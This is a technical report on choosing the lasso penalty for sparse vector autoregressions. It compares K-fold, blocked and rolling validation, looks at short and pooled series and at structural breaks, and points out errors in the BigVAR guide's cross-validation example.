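K-fold cross-validation is the standard way to tune a lasso when the observations are independent. To use it on a VAR, the forecaster first builds a table in which each row has one date's values as the target and the p previous values as predictors. The forecaster then assigns the rows at random to K groups, often five or ten, fits the model with each candidate λ to all the groups but one, and predicts the rows of the remaining group. Repeating this with each group left out in turn gives every row one squared error per candidate, and the forecaster chooses the λ with the smallest average.

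Ordinary cross-validation uses the data more fully than rolling validation does. In the example with T = 100 and four lags, observations 1 to 66 give 62 rows. Ten-fold cross-validation produces 62 errors per candidate, from fits to about 56 rows each, and needs 100 fits in total. Rolling validation produces 33 errors per candidate, from fits to 45 rows on average, and needs 330 fits. The penalty chosen by ten-fold cross-validation also suits the larger hold-out fits slightly better. By the square-root rule given earlier, it is too small for them by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.3 for rolling validation.

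The usual objection to ordinary cross-validation is that neighbouring observations depend on each other, so a held-out row resembles rows used to fit the model. Most fits also include observations from after the held-out date, which a real forecaster would not have. With four lags, the held-out value is a predictor in the next four rows, and three or four of those usually stay in the fitting data. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of the field, adds that many forecasting methods work through a series in order and cannot handle missing values. This doesn't affect a VAR, because each row already contains all the lags it needs.

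### Why K-fold can work for autoregressions

Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018) argued in *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series* that K-fold cross-validation is valid for purely autoregressive models with uncorrelated errors. A model is purely autoregressive if its only predictors are past values of the series it forecasts.

Lusompa (2025), in *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation*, sets out the reasoning for a single series. Let $\mu_t$ be the part of $y_t$ that the past can predict, $u_t$ the noise, and $\tilde\mu_t$ the prediction from a model fitted without row t. The squared error of that prediction is

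$$(y_t - \tilde\mu_t)^2 = u_t^2 + 2u_t(\mu_t - \tilde\mu_t) + (\mu_t - \tilde\mu_t)^2$$

The first term is the same for every candidate λ, so it doesn't affect the choice. The last term measures how far the model's prediction is from the best possible one, which is what the forecaster wants to compare. Cross-validation therefore ranks the candidates correctly on average if the middle term averages to zero. The middle term does average to zero with independent data, because a model fitted without row t contains no information about $u_t$.

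Bergmeir and colleagues treat the middle term as approximately zero for time series too. They then show that dependence between observations does not distort the variance of the predictions if the noise in different rows is uncorrelated, because the past then affects each observation only through the predictors, which the model accounts for.

The condition holds when the model contains every lag that matters, even if it also contains some that don't. *lassopack* (2019), the paper on a Stata package for the lasso, concludes that K-fold suits autoregressions with more lags than necessary. Sparse VARs seem to fit this description, since they start with a generous number of lags and use the penalty to remove the surplus. The result does not cover models with outside series, such as the US application in which 20 of the 40 series were only predictors.

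### What happens when lags are missing

If the model leaves out a lag that matters, its errors contain the missing effect and are correlated over time. K-fold then tends to understate the forecast error (*Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, 2022). A large penalty has the same effect as leaving out lags, because the signal that shrinkage removes ends up in the errors. The condition of Bergmeir and colleagues can therefore hold for the smallest penalties on the grid and fail near λ_max.

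A constructed example shows how much ordinary cross-validation can underestimate forecast error. The series has 50 observations and variance one, and each value is 0.8 times the previous value plus noise. The empty model forecasts the next value with the average of the 50 observations, and its expected squared error is 1.00. Leave-one-out cross-validation, which is K-fold with a single row in each group, predicts each observation from the average of the other 49, with an expected squared error of 0.87. The error is lower because a held-out observation has similar values on both sides that pull the average toward it, while a future observation has them on only one side.

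K-fold therefore makes the empty model look 13% better than it is. It still ranks the models correctly in this case, because a model with one lag has an error of about 0.37. If each value is only 0.3 times the previous one, the bias shrinks to less than 2%, while the one-lag model's true advantage is about 7%. The bias would change the choice only if the difference between two candidates' true errors were smaller than the difference in their biases. Here it favors penalties that are too large.

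Forecasters can test the condition by checking whether the errors are correlated over time. Caceres and Hyndman's *CVar*, a function in R's forecast package that runs K-fold cross-validation on a single series, includes a Ljung-Box test for this. The test adds up the squared correlations between errors up to 24 periods apart by default and checks whether the total is too large to be chance. In a VAR, the forecaster should also check whether one series' errors are correlated with another's earlier errors.

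### A bias that remains with the right model

Lusompa shows that the middle term does not average to exactly zero in a finite sample, even if the model is correct and the noise is unpredictable from the past. The noise $u_t$ is part of $y_t$, which is a predictor in the next row and influences every later value of the series. Coefficients fitted to later rows therefore depend on $u_t$, even though row t was not in the fitting data. In ordinary regression, this problem would disappear if the noise were unrelated to the predictors at all dates, past and future, but a model with lagged values of its own target can never meet that condition.

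Lusompa's counterexample is the simplest possible autoregression, with one series and one lag. The middle term averages to zero only for the last observation in the sample, because no later rows exist. Rolling validation makes every target the last observation of its own sample, so the term averages to zero at every origin. This is the best theoretical argument for respecting time order when the series is stable.

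It is unclear how much this argument matters in practice. The bias can differ between candidates and so change which one is chosen, but Lusompa does not estimate its size, and the bias vanishes as the series gets longer. *Bootstrapping Generalization Error Bounds for Time Series* (2017) also proves that, for long series, the K-fold estimate converges to the true error despite the dependence. The dispute therefore concerns short series, where rolling validation is also biased because its early fits use few observations and so have larger errors than a model fitted to all the data.

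### Blocks and gaps

Several schemes keep most of the data efficiency of K-fold while reducing the dependence between the fitting data and the held-out rows. A simple one makes each fold a block of consecutive rows instead of a random set. If 62 rows are split into ten blocks, only the held-out rows near the edge of a block have close neighbours in the fitting data.

In 1994, Prabir Burman, Edmond Chow and Deborah Nolan proposed h-block validation, which holds out one observation at a time and also drops the h observations on each side of it from the fit. With h = 3, for example, the model that predicts observation 50 is fitted to observations 1 to 46 and 54 onwards. *Econometrics of Machine Learning Methods in Economic Forecasting* (2023) recommends leaving a gap of this kind when the regression omits something and its errors are correlated.

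In the constructed example above, a gap of four nearly removes the bias. For an observation in the middle of the sample, the expected error of the empty model rises from 0.84 without a gap to 1.02 with one, close to the true 1.00. Schnaubelt (2019), in *A comparison of machine learning model validation schemes for non-stationary time series*, advises making the gap long enough that observations h apart are independent. Following that advice here would require a much longer gap, because values ten periods apart still have a correlation of 0.11.

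Jeffrey Racine showed in 2000 that h-block validation can keep choosing the wrong model however long the series becomes, because it holds out only one observation at a time. His hv-block method holds out a block of 2v + 1 observations and drops h more on each side from the training data. The block moves forward one observation at a time, so the method needs many fits. With 62 rows, v = 3 and h = 4, each fit to a block in the middle uses 47 rows, and ten candidates need 560 fits. Many users instead use non-overlapping blocks with a gap.

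Another option keeps the random groups but drops every fitting row that shares a value with a held-out row. With four lags, this removes up to eight neighbours for each held-out row, which leaves very little to fit. The table compares the schemes on the 62 rows, with ten candidate penalties:

| Scheme | Errors per candidate | Rows in each fit | Fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling validation | 33 | 29 to 61 | 330 |
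| Ten random groups | 62 | About 56 | 100 |
| Ten random groups, sharing rows dropped | 62 | About 24 | 100 |
| Ten blocks | 62 | About 56 | 100 |
| Ten blocks, gap of four | 62 | About 48 to 52 | 100 |
| One row at a time, gap of four | 62 | 53 to 57 | 620 |
| BigVAR's leave-one-out option | 33 | 61 | 330 |

The BigVAR guide on CRAN describes the last scheme as a pseudo leave-one-out procedure that respects the time order. It moves through the training period one date at a time, as rolling validation does, but fits each model to all the other rows up to T₂, including later ones, so its predictions are not true forecasts. The guide recommends it when data are limited, since the earliest fits use 61 rows instead of 29. The scheme never uses the hold-out period, so the final test is still out of sample.

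Any scheme in the table can provide the same protection. For example, a forecaster can choose λ by K-fold on the first two thirds of the series, then measure accuracy by forecasting the last third in order.

### Which scheme measures error best?

Studies usually compare these schemes by how closely each one's error estimate matches the error on later data. In *On the use of cross-validation for time series predictor evaluation* (2012), Bergmeir and Benítez compared cross-validation with a single test on the last block of the series. They used simulated and real stationary series, whose mean, variance and pattern of dependence stay constant over time. They found no practical harm from ignoring the time order, and cross-validation gave more robust estimates than the last block did. They suggested using blocks of consecutive observations as the folds.

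Bergmeir and colleagues (2018) tested their theorem by simulation, with 1,000 series of 200 values from each of three processes. In the first, each value depended on the previous three. The second was a moving average, in which each value depends on the current and previous shocks, and the third was a monthly seasonal series modelled on accidental deaths in the US. K-fold gave more accurate estimates than a single out-of-sample test when the model was correctly specified. It also compared well with cross-validation that used random groups and dropped the dependent rows.

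Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (2019), in *Evaluating time series forecasting models*, argued that this design favoured cross-validation because K-fold averages over several test sets, while the out-of-sample method had only one. They repeated the simulations with eleven methods and five lags in every model. For the three-lag process, the method with the best average rank moves forward through the series in blocks and leaves a gap before each test block. For the moving average process, cross-validation was best and the forward-moving methods were worst. For the seasonal process, the differences were small compared with their variation. Five lags cannot capture a dependence on the value twelve months earlier, so the condition for K-fold fails for the seasonal process.

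They then turned to 62 real series, mostly a few thousand observations long and recorded daily, hourly or half-hourly. They used the first 70% of each series to estimate the error and the rest to measure it. Cross-validation tended to understate the error, and out-of-sample methods tended to overstate it. The results also depended on stationarity:

| Series | Best average rank | Rank of random K-fold |
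|---|---|---|
| 31 stationary | Random K-fold | First |
| 31 non-stationary | Tests on later data, from one or several split points | Among the worst |

Cerqueira and colleagues' main results come from a rule-based regression method, but they report similar conclusions for the lasso. They also varied the length of the simulated series from 100 to 3,000 and found no noticeable effect on the methods' accuracy. This is some evidence against the claim that K-fold is especially valuable for short series. However, these were single series with five lags, and a VAR with hundreds of coefficients per equation depends much more on the number of rows.

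Schnaubelt tested the role of stationarity more directly by simulating autoregressions whose mean, coefficients or variance drifted over time. He compared eight schemes on 1,000 series of 10,000 values per process, using linear models, random forests and neural networks. Cross-validation had the smallest errors when the process was stable, but the forward-moving schemes often did better when the coefficients changed by about 10% over the sample. He also tried to predict which S&P 500 shares would beat the median return. There, the gap between cross-validation and the forward-moving schemes was about 10% of the error being estimated, and random K-fold was the worst.

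### Which scheme chooses best?

To tune λ, a forecaster needs to rank the candidates correctly more than to estimate each one's error accurately. An estimate that is 10% too low for every λ leaves the ranking unchanged, but one that is nearly right on average can lead to poor choices if its mistakes differ from one λ to the next. Schnaubelt similarly recommends low bias for measuring a final model's error and low variance for choosing between models.

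Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares (2021), in *Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting*, tested how well ten estimation methods select a forecasting model. They used 3,111 real series, most of them daily series with at least 500 observations. For each series, they used each method to choose among 50 autoregressive models based on the first 70% of the data. They then compared the chosen model's root-mean-square error on the last 30% with that of the best of the 50.

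The methods found the best model for only 7% to 10% of the series, compared with 2% for a random pick. But the chosen model's error was on average only 0.28% to 0.58% higher than the best model's. In MSFE, the gap between the best and worst methods is therefore about 0.6%. The chosen model's excess error was considerably larger for the shorter series. These results suggest that, with long series, the choice of scheme matters much less for tuning than for measuring error.

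They also tried replacing the average error with the average rank, so that one very large error could not determine the choice of λ. The two methods worked about equally well. In the earlier invented example of four forecasts, the average ranks for λ = 5, 10 and 20 are 2.0, 1.75 and 2.25, so λ = 10 is best by both measures.

In a 2022 article on machine learning for macroeconomic forecasting, Philippe Goulet Coulombe and colleagues tuned models of US monthly series by K-fold, by validation on later data and by information criteria, and concluded that K-fold was the best practice. This is the most relevant evidence for economists because they scored the forecasts that each rule led to. However, their models forecast one target at a time and many were non-linear, so the result does not transfer directly to a sparse VAR.

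Ballarin (2023), in *Ridge Regularized Estimation of VAR Models for Inference*, compared the penalties chosen under different schemes for a VAR. He simulated 1,000 samples from a model of three macroeconomic series and fitted a ten-lag VAR with a separate ridge penalty for each lag. In one scheme, he fitted the model to the first 80% of each sample and tested it on the last 20%. In the others, he used cross-validation with five blocks, ten blocks, or ten blocks with the dependent rows dropped.

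On average, the single split gave much heavier penalties at the early lags and slightly lighter ones at the later lags. The early lags usually carry most of the signal, so the difference could matter. The block schemes gave largely similar penalties, except at lag 2, where dropping the dependent rows changed the average. Under every scheme, the penalties varied considerably between samples from the same model, which suggests that a single data set provides little information about the best penalty at each lag.

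Ballarin did not compare the resulting forecasts, so his study does not show whether the heavier or the lighter penalties were better. The single split also differs from rolling validation, which tests forecasts from many origins. Still, his results are a reason not to replace rolling validation or blocks with a single split to save computation.

For choosing λ in a stable VAR with enough lags, K-fold or blocked cross-validation is thus a reasonable alternative to rolling validation and takes less computation. No study in this report compares them on sparse VARs with thousands of coefficients, so the evidence for that case is indirect.

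### A faulty example in the BigVAR guide

The BigVAR guide may give readers a much worse impression of K-fold, because its short program for ten-fold cross-validation contains errors. As a result of these errors, the program chooses λ = 5.61, about 200 times the 0.0276 that rolling validation chose for the same simulated data.

The most serious error is in the predictions. To predict the nine or ten targets in each held-out group, the program uses the nine or ten earliest predictor rows from the other nine groups instead of the held-out group's own rows. It may therefore predict the values at date 80 from the values just before date 10. Such predictors are almost useless, so a penalty that removes them looks best.

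The program also damages the fits by deleting the held-out observations and passing the rest to BigVAR as if they were consecutive. If observation 50 is held out, BigVAR uses observation 49 as the first lag of observation 51. With five lags and a tenth of the observations held out, about 41% of the fitting rows contain at least one wrong lag.

The error measure is wrong as well. The program adds up the absolute errors of the three series and squares the total, instead of adding up the squares. Errors of 0.1 in each series count as 0.09 instead of 0.03, while a single error of 0.3 counts as 0.09 under both measures. Compared with the sum of squares, the program therefore favours models that concentrate their errors in one series.

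Even without these errors, the program could not have matched the result of rolling validation. The largest penalty on its grid is 50 times the smallest, and 5.61 is on the grid, so the smallest is at least 0.11.

A correct program builds the table of lags once, before the split, and takes the fitting rows and the held-out rows from it. For the lasso, any routine that accepts a table of predictors can fit the series one at a time. The program should use the same groups for every series and, for each λ, add up the squared errors across series.

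## What goes wrong when the series is short?

Rolling validation divides a series into three parts, and a short series has too few observations for all of them. With 60 observations, the default split uses 20 for the first fit and leaves 20 forecasts for choosing λ and 20 for measuring accuracy. Series this short are common outside economics. Fisher, Kim and colleagues (2020) say in *Penalized Estimation and Forecasting of Multiple Subject Intensive Longitudinal Data* that diary studies in psychology usually have 30 to 100 entries per person, often with 10 to 20 questions per entry.

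### Few forecasts to compare

An average of a few squared errors is unreliable. Suppose the forecast errors of one series are independent and normal with variance σ². Each squared error then has mean σ² and variance 2σ⁴, so an MSFE over n forecasts has a standard error of

$$\sigma^2\sqrt{2/n}$$

This is 28% of the MSFE for n = 25 and 45% for n = 10.

To choose λ, however, the forecaster only needs to know which candidate is better, and all candidates forecast the same observations, so shocks that hurt all of them largely cancel out. Let $e_t$ be the better candidate's error and $d_t$ the amount by which the worse candidate's forecast differs from the better one's. Their squared errors differ by

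$$(e_t - d_t)^2 - e_t^2 = d_t^2 - 2e_t d_t$$

and the shared term $e_t^2$ drops out. If $d_t$ is independent of $e_t$, with mean zero and variance gσ², the worse candidate's true MSFE is higher by a fraction g. The average difference over n forecasts has a standard error of about 2σ²√(g/n). For candidates whose true errors differ by 2%, this paired standard error is a fifth of the standard error of a single MSFE:

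| Forecasts | Standard error of one MSFE | Standard error of the paired difference | Chance that the worse candidate wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45% | 8.9% | 41% |
| 25 | 28% | 5.7% | 36% |
| 33 | 25% | 4.9% | 34% |
| 100 | 14% | 2.8% | 24% |
| 400 | 7% | 1.4% | 8% |

With 25 forecasts, choosing between these two candidates is only a little better than tossing a coin. A wrong choice raises the error by just 2%, though, so the average increase is 0.7%. Larger mistakes are rarer but add more error on average. In the constructed example with 80 predictors, the error of least squares was 28% higher than that of the best λ. By the same calculation, a candidate that bad would still beat the best one in about 11% of cases with 25 forecasts, raising the error by 3% on average.

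When several series share one λ, each date supplies several squared errors. If the series were independent, 25 dates and 16 series would give 400 errors, as in the last row of the table. But errors on the same date are usually related, so the gain is smaller.

In the example from the BigVAR guide on CRAN, the lasso's hold-out mean squared forecast error is 6% lower than that of least squares, but it has a standard error of 11% over 34 forecasts. The difference is only about half a standard error, so without a paired comparison it is no evidence that the penalty helped.

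### Sixteen product categories over 76 weeks

In their survey, Basu and Matteson tested sparse models on a short real series of sales growth in 16 product categories, such as beer and cereals, at one store of the US supermarket chain Dominick's. The survey describes the data as monthly in places, but 76 observations between January 1993 and July 1994 must be weekly.

With ten lags, the model has 2,560 coefficients. The default cuts fall at weeks 25 and 50, so 25 forecasts choose λ and 26 measure accuracy. Basu and Matteson compared three versions of the penalty that favours short lags with a lasso and two simple benchmarks:

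| Method | Hold-out MSFE |
|---|---|
| Short lags, one longest lag for each target series | 0.970 |
| Short lags, with priority for a series' own past | 0.964 |
| Short lags, one longest lag for each pair of series | 0.950 |
| Lasso | 1.120 |
| Past average | 1.174 |
| Random walk | 3.785 |

The three short-lag versions each have a standard error of about 0.091, while the largest gap between them is 0.020. A paired comparison could detect a smaller gap than these standard errors suggest. But for 0.020 to equal two standard errors, the paired standard error would have to be 0.010, which requires a correlation above 0.99 between the two versions' squared errors. Basu and Matteson publish no paired figures and note little separation among the three.

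They also describe all three as significantly better than the other methods. The evidence for this is clear against the random walk but weaker against the lasso, whose error is 0.150 to 0.170 higher, or 1.6 to 1.9 standard errors of a single MSFE. A paired test might show that the difference from the lasso is significant, but the published figures are not enough to tell.

The standard error also shows how much information the 16 series add. If all 416 hold-out errors were independent and normal, the standard error would be about 7% of the MSFE. The reported value is nearly 10%, which is what about 220 independent normal errors would give.

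### A penalty tuned for a smaller sample

In the supermarket example, the first fit has 15 usable rows for the 160 slopes in each equation, because ten of the 25 weeks serve only as lags. The last training fit has 39 rows, and a final model fitted to all the data has 66. The training errors therefore come from models fitted to less data than the final model.

Small fits make weak penalties look worse than they will be in the final model. Each equation in the BigVAR guide's example has 13 coefficients. By the least-squares formula given earlier, estimating them without a penalty from n rows adds about 13/n of the noise variance to the expected error. That is 45% at the first origin, where n = 29, and 30% on average over the training period, but 14% for a final fit to 96 rows. The average added error in rolling validation is therefore more than twice that of the final fit, which pushes the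 choice towards larger penalties.

The size of the resulting mismatch follows from the square-root rule given earlier. In full, the rule puts the best λ for an averaged loss near a constant times √(log q / n), where q is the number of coefficients. With the default cuts, the training fits use T/2 observations on average and the final fit uses T. Suppose that validation finds the best λ for the average training fit. Then

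$$\frac{\lambda_{\text{chosen}}}{\lambda_{\text{best at }T}} = \frac{\sqrt{\log q/(T/2)}}{\sqrt{\log q/T}} = \sqrt{2} \approx 1.4$$

so a fixed λ ends up about 1.4 times too large. For a summed loss, whose best λ grows with √n, it ends up at 1/√2, or about 0.7 times the right size. These factors are a derivation from the theoretical rate, and no study cited here has measured them.

The final model's penalty is therefore too weak in BigVAR, which sums the squared errors, and too strong in Fisher and colleagues' method, which averages them. Lags make this mismatch larger in short series. In the supermarket example, the training fits have 27 rows on average and the final fit has 66, so the penalty is off by a factor of 1.56 instead of 1.41.

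In the constructed example with 80 predictors, a penalty 1.4 times the right size raises the error on new data by about 3%, and one 0.7 times the right size raises it by about 1%.

Forecasters can correct the mismatch by tuning a multiplier c instead of λ. At an origin with n rows, they set λ = c/√n for an averaged loss or c√n for a summed one, then reuse the chosen c in the final fit. *Latent community paths in VAR-type models via dynamic directed spectral co-clustering* (2026) does this for a model with separate coefficients for each season. Its baseline penalty shrinks with the square root of the number of usable observations in the season. Cross-validation with ten blocks then selects a common multiplier from 19 values between 0.10 and 1.00.

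*Environmental Risk Assessment via Nonhomogeneous Hidden Semi-Markov Models with Penalized Vector Auto-Regression* (2025) applies the same idea to a system that switches between hidden states, making the penalty for each state proportional to the square root of that state's effective sample size. Rescaling requires no extra fits, but a gain of 1% to 3% is too small to detect in most short series.

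### Moving the cuts

The hold-out period takes a third of the data. The final model uses all T observations to estimate the coefficients, but those in the hold-out period have no influence on λ. The hold-out period provides an accuracy figure, but this is very noisy if there is only one series. With 26 forecasts, its standard error is 28%.

Forecasters can move both cuts. The table below compares the choices for the supermarket data with ten lags. The last column is the factor by which λ would be too large under an averaged loss.

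| First and second cut | Forecasts that choose λ | Standard error of one series' MSFE | Average rows in training fits | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 and 50 (default) | 25 | 28% | 27 | 1.56 |
| 15 and 50 | 35 | 24% | 22 | 1.73 |
| 25 and 73 | 48 | 20% | 38.5 | 1.31 |
| 25 and 76 (no hold-out) | 51 | 20% | 40 | 1.28 |
| 38 and 76 (no hold-out) | 38 | 23% | 46.5 | 1.19 |

Starting the validation period earlier helps least. The ten extra forecasts come from the worst fits, the first of which has only five rows of training data, and the mismatch in training size between the validation fits and the final fit grows. An earlier start makes more sense when the model has one or two lags and few series.

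Dropping the hold-out doubles the number of forecasts used to choose λ and reduces the mismatch, but the lowest training error, with its selection bias, is then the only measure of accuracy. For a single λ, that bias is much smaller than the 28% standard error of a 26-week hold-out for one series. A forecaster who has already settled on a model and only wants good forecasts can therefore do without the hold-out, but it is still needed for comparing several penalty structures.

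*Autotune* describes a layout similar to the last row of the table. It divides the series into 2K consecutive blocks, fits the model to the first K, forecasts the next block, adds that block to the fitting data, and repeats until the series ends. The first fit uses half the data, and each candidate penalty needs only K fits. Leave-one-out validation and blocked folds, described earlier, avoid small early fits altogether.

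### The one-standard-error rule

A common way to allow for noise is to take the largest λ whose validation error is within one standard error of the minimum, because the sparser model is preferable when the data are too noisy to tell two models apart. *Autotune* lists this rule as one of two that glmnet recommends for cross-validation. BigVAR's fitted object has a field named ONESE, which is off by default.

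The rule works badly when the standard error is large. In the constructed example, the expected error on new data is 1.10 at the best penalty, λ = 21, and 1.23 for the empty model. Suppose the measured errors equal these values. With 25 forecasts, the standard error is 28%, so every model with an error up to about 1.4 is acceptable and the rule picks the empty one. With 100 forecasts, the limit is about 1.25 and the rule still picks the empty model, whose error is 12% above the lowest. With 400 forecasts, the limit is about 1.17. The rule then picks λ = 28 from the penalties in the table, which raises the error by 2% and cuts the surviving coefficients from 15 to eight.

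The rule works better with the standard error of the paired difference. For λ = 21 versus the empty model, that standard error is about 0.14 with 25 forecasts and 0.07 with 100, while the true gap is 0.13. The paired rule would therefore usually reject the empty model with 100 forecasts, but could keep or reject it with 25.

With an averaged loss, the chosen λ is already too large for the final fit, and the one-standard-error rule makes it larger still. With a summed loss, the chosen λ is too small, and the rule raises it. For forecasting from a short series, the λ with the lowest cross-validation error is the safer choice. The one-standard-error rule suits forecasters who value a model with few coefficients more than accuracy.

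### Pooling several short series

Diary studies record the same variables for many people, so a model can share information between them. The 2020 paper by Fisher and colleagues introduced a method for this, called multi-VAR. It uses a one-lag VAR and writes each person's coefficients as a common table C plus a personal table $U_i$. For M people with N usable dates each, it minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\lVert Y_i - (C + U_i) Z_i\rVert^2 + \lambda_1 \lVert C\rVert_1 + \lambda_2\sum_{i=1}^{M} \lVert U_i\rVert_1$$

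where $Y_i$ holds person i's targets, $Z_i$ the values one period earlier, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of absolute entries. A large λ₁ removes the common table and leaves separate models. A large λ₂ removes the personal tables and leaves one model for everyone.

The ratio r = λ₂/λ₁ determines how much of a coefficient is treated as common. Suppose three people have coefficients of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6 for the same relationship. The common value c minimises |c| + r(|0.2 − c| + |0.3 − c| + |0.6 − c|). If r is below 1/3, c is zero. If r is between 1/3 and 1, c is 0.2, the part that all three share, and if r is above 1, c is the median, 0.3.

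Fisher and colleagues choose the two penalties by rolling validation, trying 20 values for each. The first cut is at T/3 and the second at T − 3, which leaves only three observations as a hold-out. With T = 30, the first fit has nine rows, and the penalties are chosen using everyone's forecast errors at 17 dates.

The simulations covered 10 or 20 people with 10, 20 or 30 variables and 30, 50 or 100 dates, and 5% of the coefficients were nonzero. The penalties were chosen by rolling validation and, separately, by comparing the estimates with the true coefficients, which is possible only in a simulation. Comparing the two shows how much worse the estimates are when rolling validation chooses the penalties. The third method in the table is an adaptive version, which penalises a coefficient less if a preliminary estimate of it is large.

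| Method | Penalty choice | True nonzero coefficients found | True zeros wrongly included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate lassos | True coefficients | 88% | 19% |
| Separate lassos | Rolling validation | 87% | 20% |
| Multi-VAR | True coefficients | 93% | 22% |
| Multi-VAR | Rolling validation | 94% | 25% |
| Adaptive multi-VAR | True coefficients | 88% | 7% |
| Adaptive multi-VAR | Rolling validation | 94% | 27% |

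Rolling validation did almost no harm to the separate lassos and little to the standard multi-VAR. For the adaptive version, it almost quadrupled the share of wrongly included coefficients, which with ten variables means about 26 per person instead of seven. Fisher and colleagues list this as a limitation but do not identify the cause. Noise in the errors is unlikely to explain it, since even the smallest design has 1,700 squared errors per candidate penalty (17 dates, ten people and ten variables).

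Pooling helped most in the shortest series. With 30 dates, the multi-VAR found 88% of the nonzero coefficients and the separate lassos found 73%. The multi-VAR also included more false ones (25% against 17%). With 100 dates, the multi-VAR found 99% and the separate lassos found 98%.

The paper's forecast results contradict each other. The text gives an average one-step-ahead root-mean-square error of 0.87 for the multi-VAR and 0.89 for the separate lassos. Averaging the detailed results gives the reverse, and the separate lassos have the lower error in all 18 designs with 30 dates. Swapped column headings would explain the contradiction and would fit the recovery results better, but the paper does not resolve it. Whichever figures are right, the average errors of the pooled and separate models differ by about 2%. The detailed results for the simple benchmarks also repeat rows from the penalised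 methods.

The paper's real data come from 16 adults who rated ten positive and ten negative emotions every evening. Fisher and colleagues used the first 77 days to fit and tune the models and the next five to test them. The multi-VAR had a root-mean-square error of 0.75 one day ahead, compared with 0.82 for the separate lassos, 0.84 for each person's past average and 0.79 for a model that predicts each emotion from its own previous value. The separate lassos were slightly better than the multi-VAR four and five days ahead.

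Each of these figures is based on 320 forecast errors, one per person and emotion. If the errors were independent, the standard error of a root-mean-square error would be about 4%, so the 9% lead in one-day-ahead forecasts would be about two standard errors. A person's emotions on the same evening tend to move together, so the true uncertainty is larger, although pairing the errors would reduce it.

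In a follow-up, *Structured Estimation of Heterogeneous Time Series*, Fisher, Kim and colleagues (2023) replaced rolling validation with ten blocked folds, leaving out one block of each person's series at a time. They did this to reduce computation and make fuller use of the data.

One simulation study compared rolling-window and blocked cross-validation on 750 data sets per condition, with 15 people, ten variables and 30, 50 or 100 dates. Adaptive multi-VAR recovered the coefficients about equally well under both schemes, so the blocks' more efficient use of data brought no visible gain, even with 30 dates. One likely reason is that both schemes sum errors over 15 people and ten variables, so both have plenty of errors for choosing the penalty. The result may not hold for a single short series, and the study did not compare forecast accuracy.

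The follow-up also found that the advantage of pooling over separate models shrank as the series became longer and the people more different. When people shared few relationships, separate adaptive lassos estimated the coefficients at least as well as the pooled methods with 50 and 100 dates. *Penalized Subgrouping of Heterogeneous Time Series* (Crawford, Park and colleagues, 2024) addresses differences between people by adding tables of coefficients that only a subgroup shares, which adds a third kind of penalty to tune.

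The joint estimate still has a theoretical weakness. Its error bound depends on the person with the most nonzero personal effects, as Kim, Fisher and Pipiras (2025) point out in *Joint modeling and inference of multiple-subject high-dimensional sparse vector autoregressive models*. If 15 people have ten such effects each and one has 40, the bound for everyone is √(40/10) = 2 times what it would be without that person. Kim et al. consider this a particular problem for diary data, where the series are short and people differ a lot.

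Their alternative first fits a separate lasso to each person's data and corrects the estimates for shrinkage. It then combines them into common values using a squared loss that stops growing beyond a threshold, so people with very different coefficients have little influence. Because it starts from separate lassos, it still requires choosing a penalty for each person and each variable from one short series.

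## What if the series changes over time?

Rolling validation selects the λ that forecast best in the training period, and the forecaster then uses it on later data. A structural break (an abrupt change in how the series behave) or slow drift can make that λ a poor choice for the later period. Refitting the model at every origin gradually updates the coefficients but doesn't change λ.

### What a break does to the best penalty

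In the constructed example with 196 observations and 80 predictors, five predictors mattered, the noise had variance one and the best λ was 21. Suppose the series then changes and the forecaster collects 196 observations from the new regime, so that only λ is out of date:

| Change | Best λ | Error at the best λ | Error at λ = 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 40 predictors matter instead of five | 6 | 1.34 | 1.63 |
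| No predictor matters | Above λ_max | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Noise has twice the standard deviation | 56 | 4.21 | 4.50 |

A λ chosen before the change does the most harm when more predictors start to matter, because it halves each real effect. When the data become noisier, it keeps 45% of the useless predictors instead of 13%, and the error is 7% above the best.

If the break falls inside the training period, validation averages errors from before and after it. Suppose five predictors matter in half of the forecasts and 40 in the other half, and each fit uses data from only one regime. The average error is lowest near λ = 10, where the error in each half is within 5% of its best value. Noisy stretches have more influence because their squared errors are larger. If the noise doubles in half of the forecasts, validation selects λ near 42, which is twice the best value for the calm half and raises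 that half's error to 8% above its minimum.

Nicholson and colleagues faced this problem with four US series of 224 quarters. They tuned λ on 1985 to 2005 to leave out the early 1980s. The model's MSFE rose from 1.88 in that period to 4.55 in the hold-out. It still beat the past average (5.29), least squares with BIC (5.17) and the random walk (6.58), but by much less than its training error might suggest.

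The chosen λ, 6.94, was the second smallest of ten candidates. By the reasoning above, a λ tuned on calm years is probably too small for a period that includes the 2008 crisis. The published output gives the hold-out error only for the chosen λ, so we can't tell whether a larger one would have had a lower error.

Leaving out turbulent years is also risky. Pesaran and Smith (2024), in *High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns*, warn that estimates from a short, calm window can understate uncertainty, as happened in the financial crisis. They make the same point about the Bank of England, whose models relied on 30 years of low inflation. In February 2022 the Bank forecast 5.5% inflation for the first quarter of 2023, but the actual figure was 10.2%.

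### How much old data to keep

After a break, an expanding window mixes old and new behaviour, while a fixed-length window eventually drops the old data but gives noisier coefficients. *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006) shows that keeping some data from before the break can be optimal, because it reduces variance in exchange for some bias.

A regression with one standardised predictor and noise of variance one shows when this pays. Suppose the coefficient changed by δ, and there are m observations from before the break and n from after it. Fitting to all of them gives a bias of δm/(m + n) and a variance of about 1/(m + n), while fitting only to the new ones gives no bias and a variance of 1/n. Using all the data is better when

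$$\delta^2\Big(\frac{m}{m+n}\Big)^2 + \frac{1}{m+n} < \frac{1}{n}, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad \delta^2 < \frac{1}{m} + \frac{1}{n}$$

With 80 quarters before the break and 20 after it, the old data help unless the coefficient changed by more than 0.25. With 80 quarters on each side, the limit falls to 0.16. In a sparse model, most coefficients may be zero both before and after the break, and the old observations only help in estimating those.

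In practice the forecaster does not know δ. Pesaran and Smith note that the date of a break may be easy to find, but a recent break leaves too few observations to estimate its size. They write that "no fully satisfactory procedure" for choosing the window seems to exist, although windows of 60 or 120 months are common in finance.

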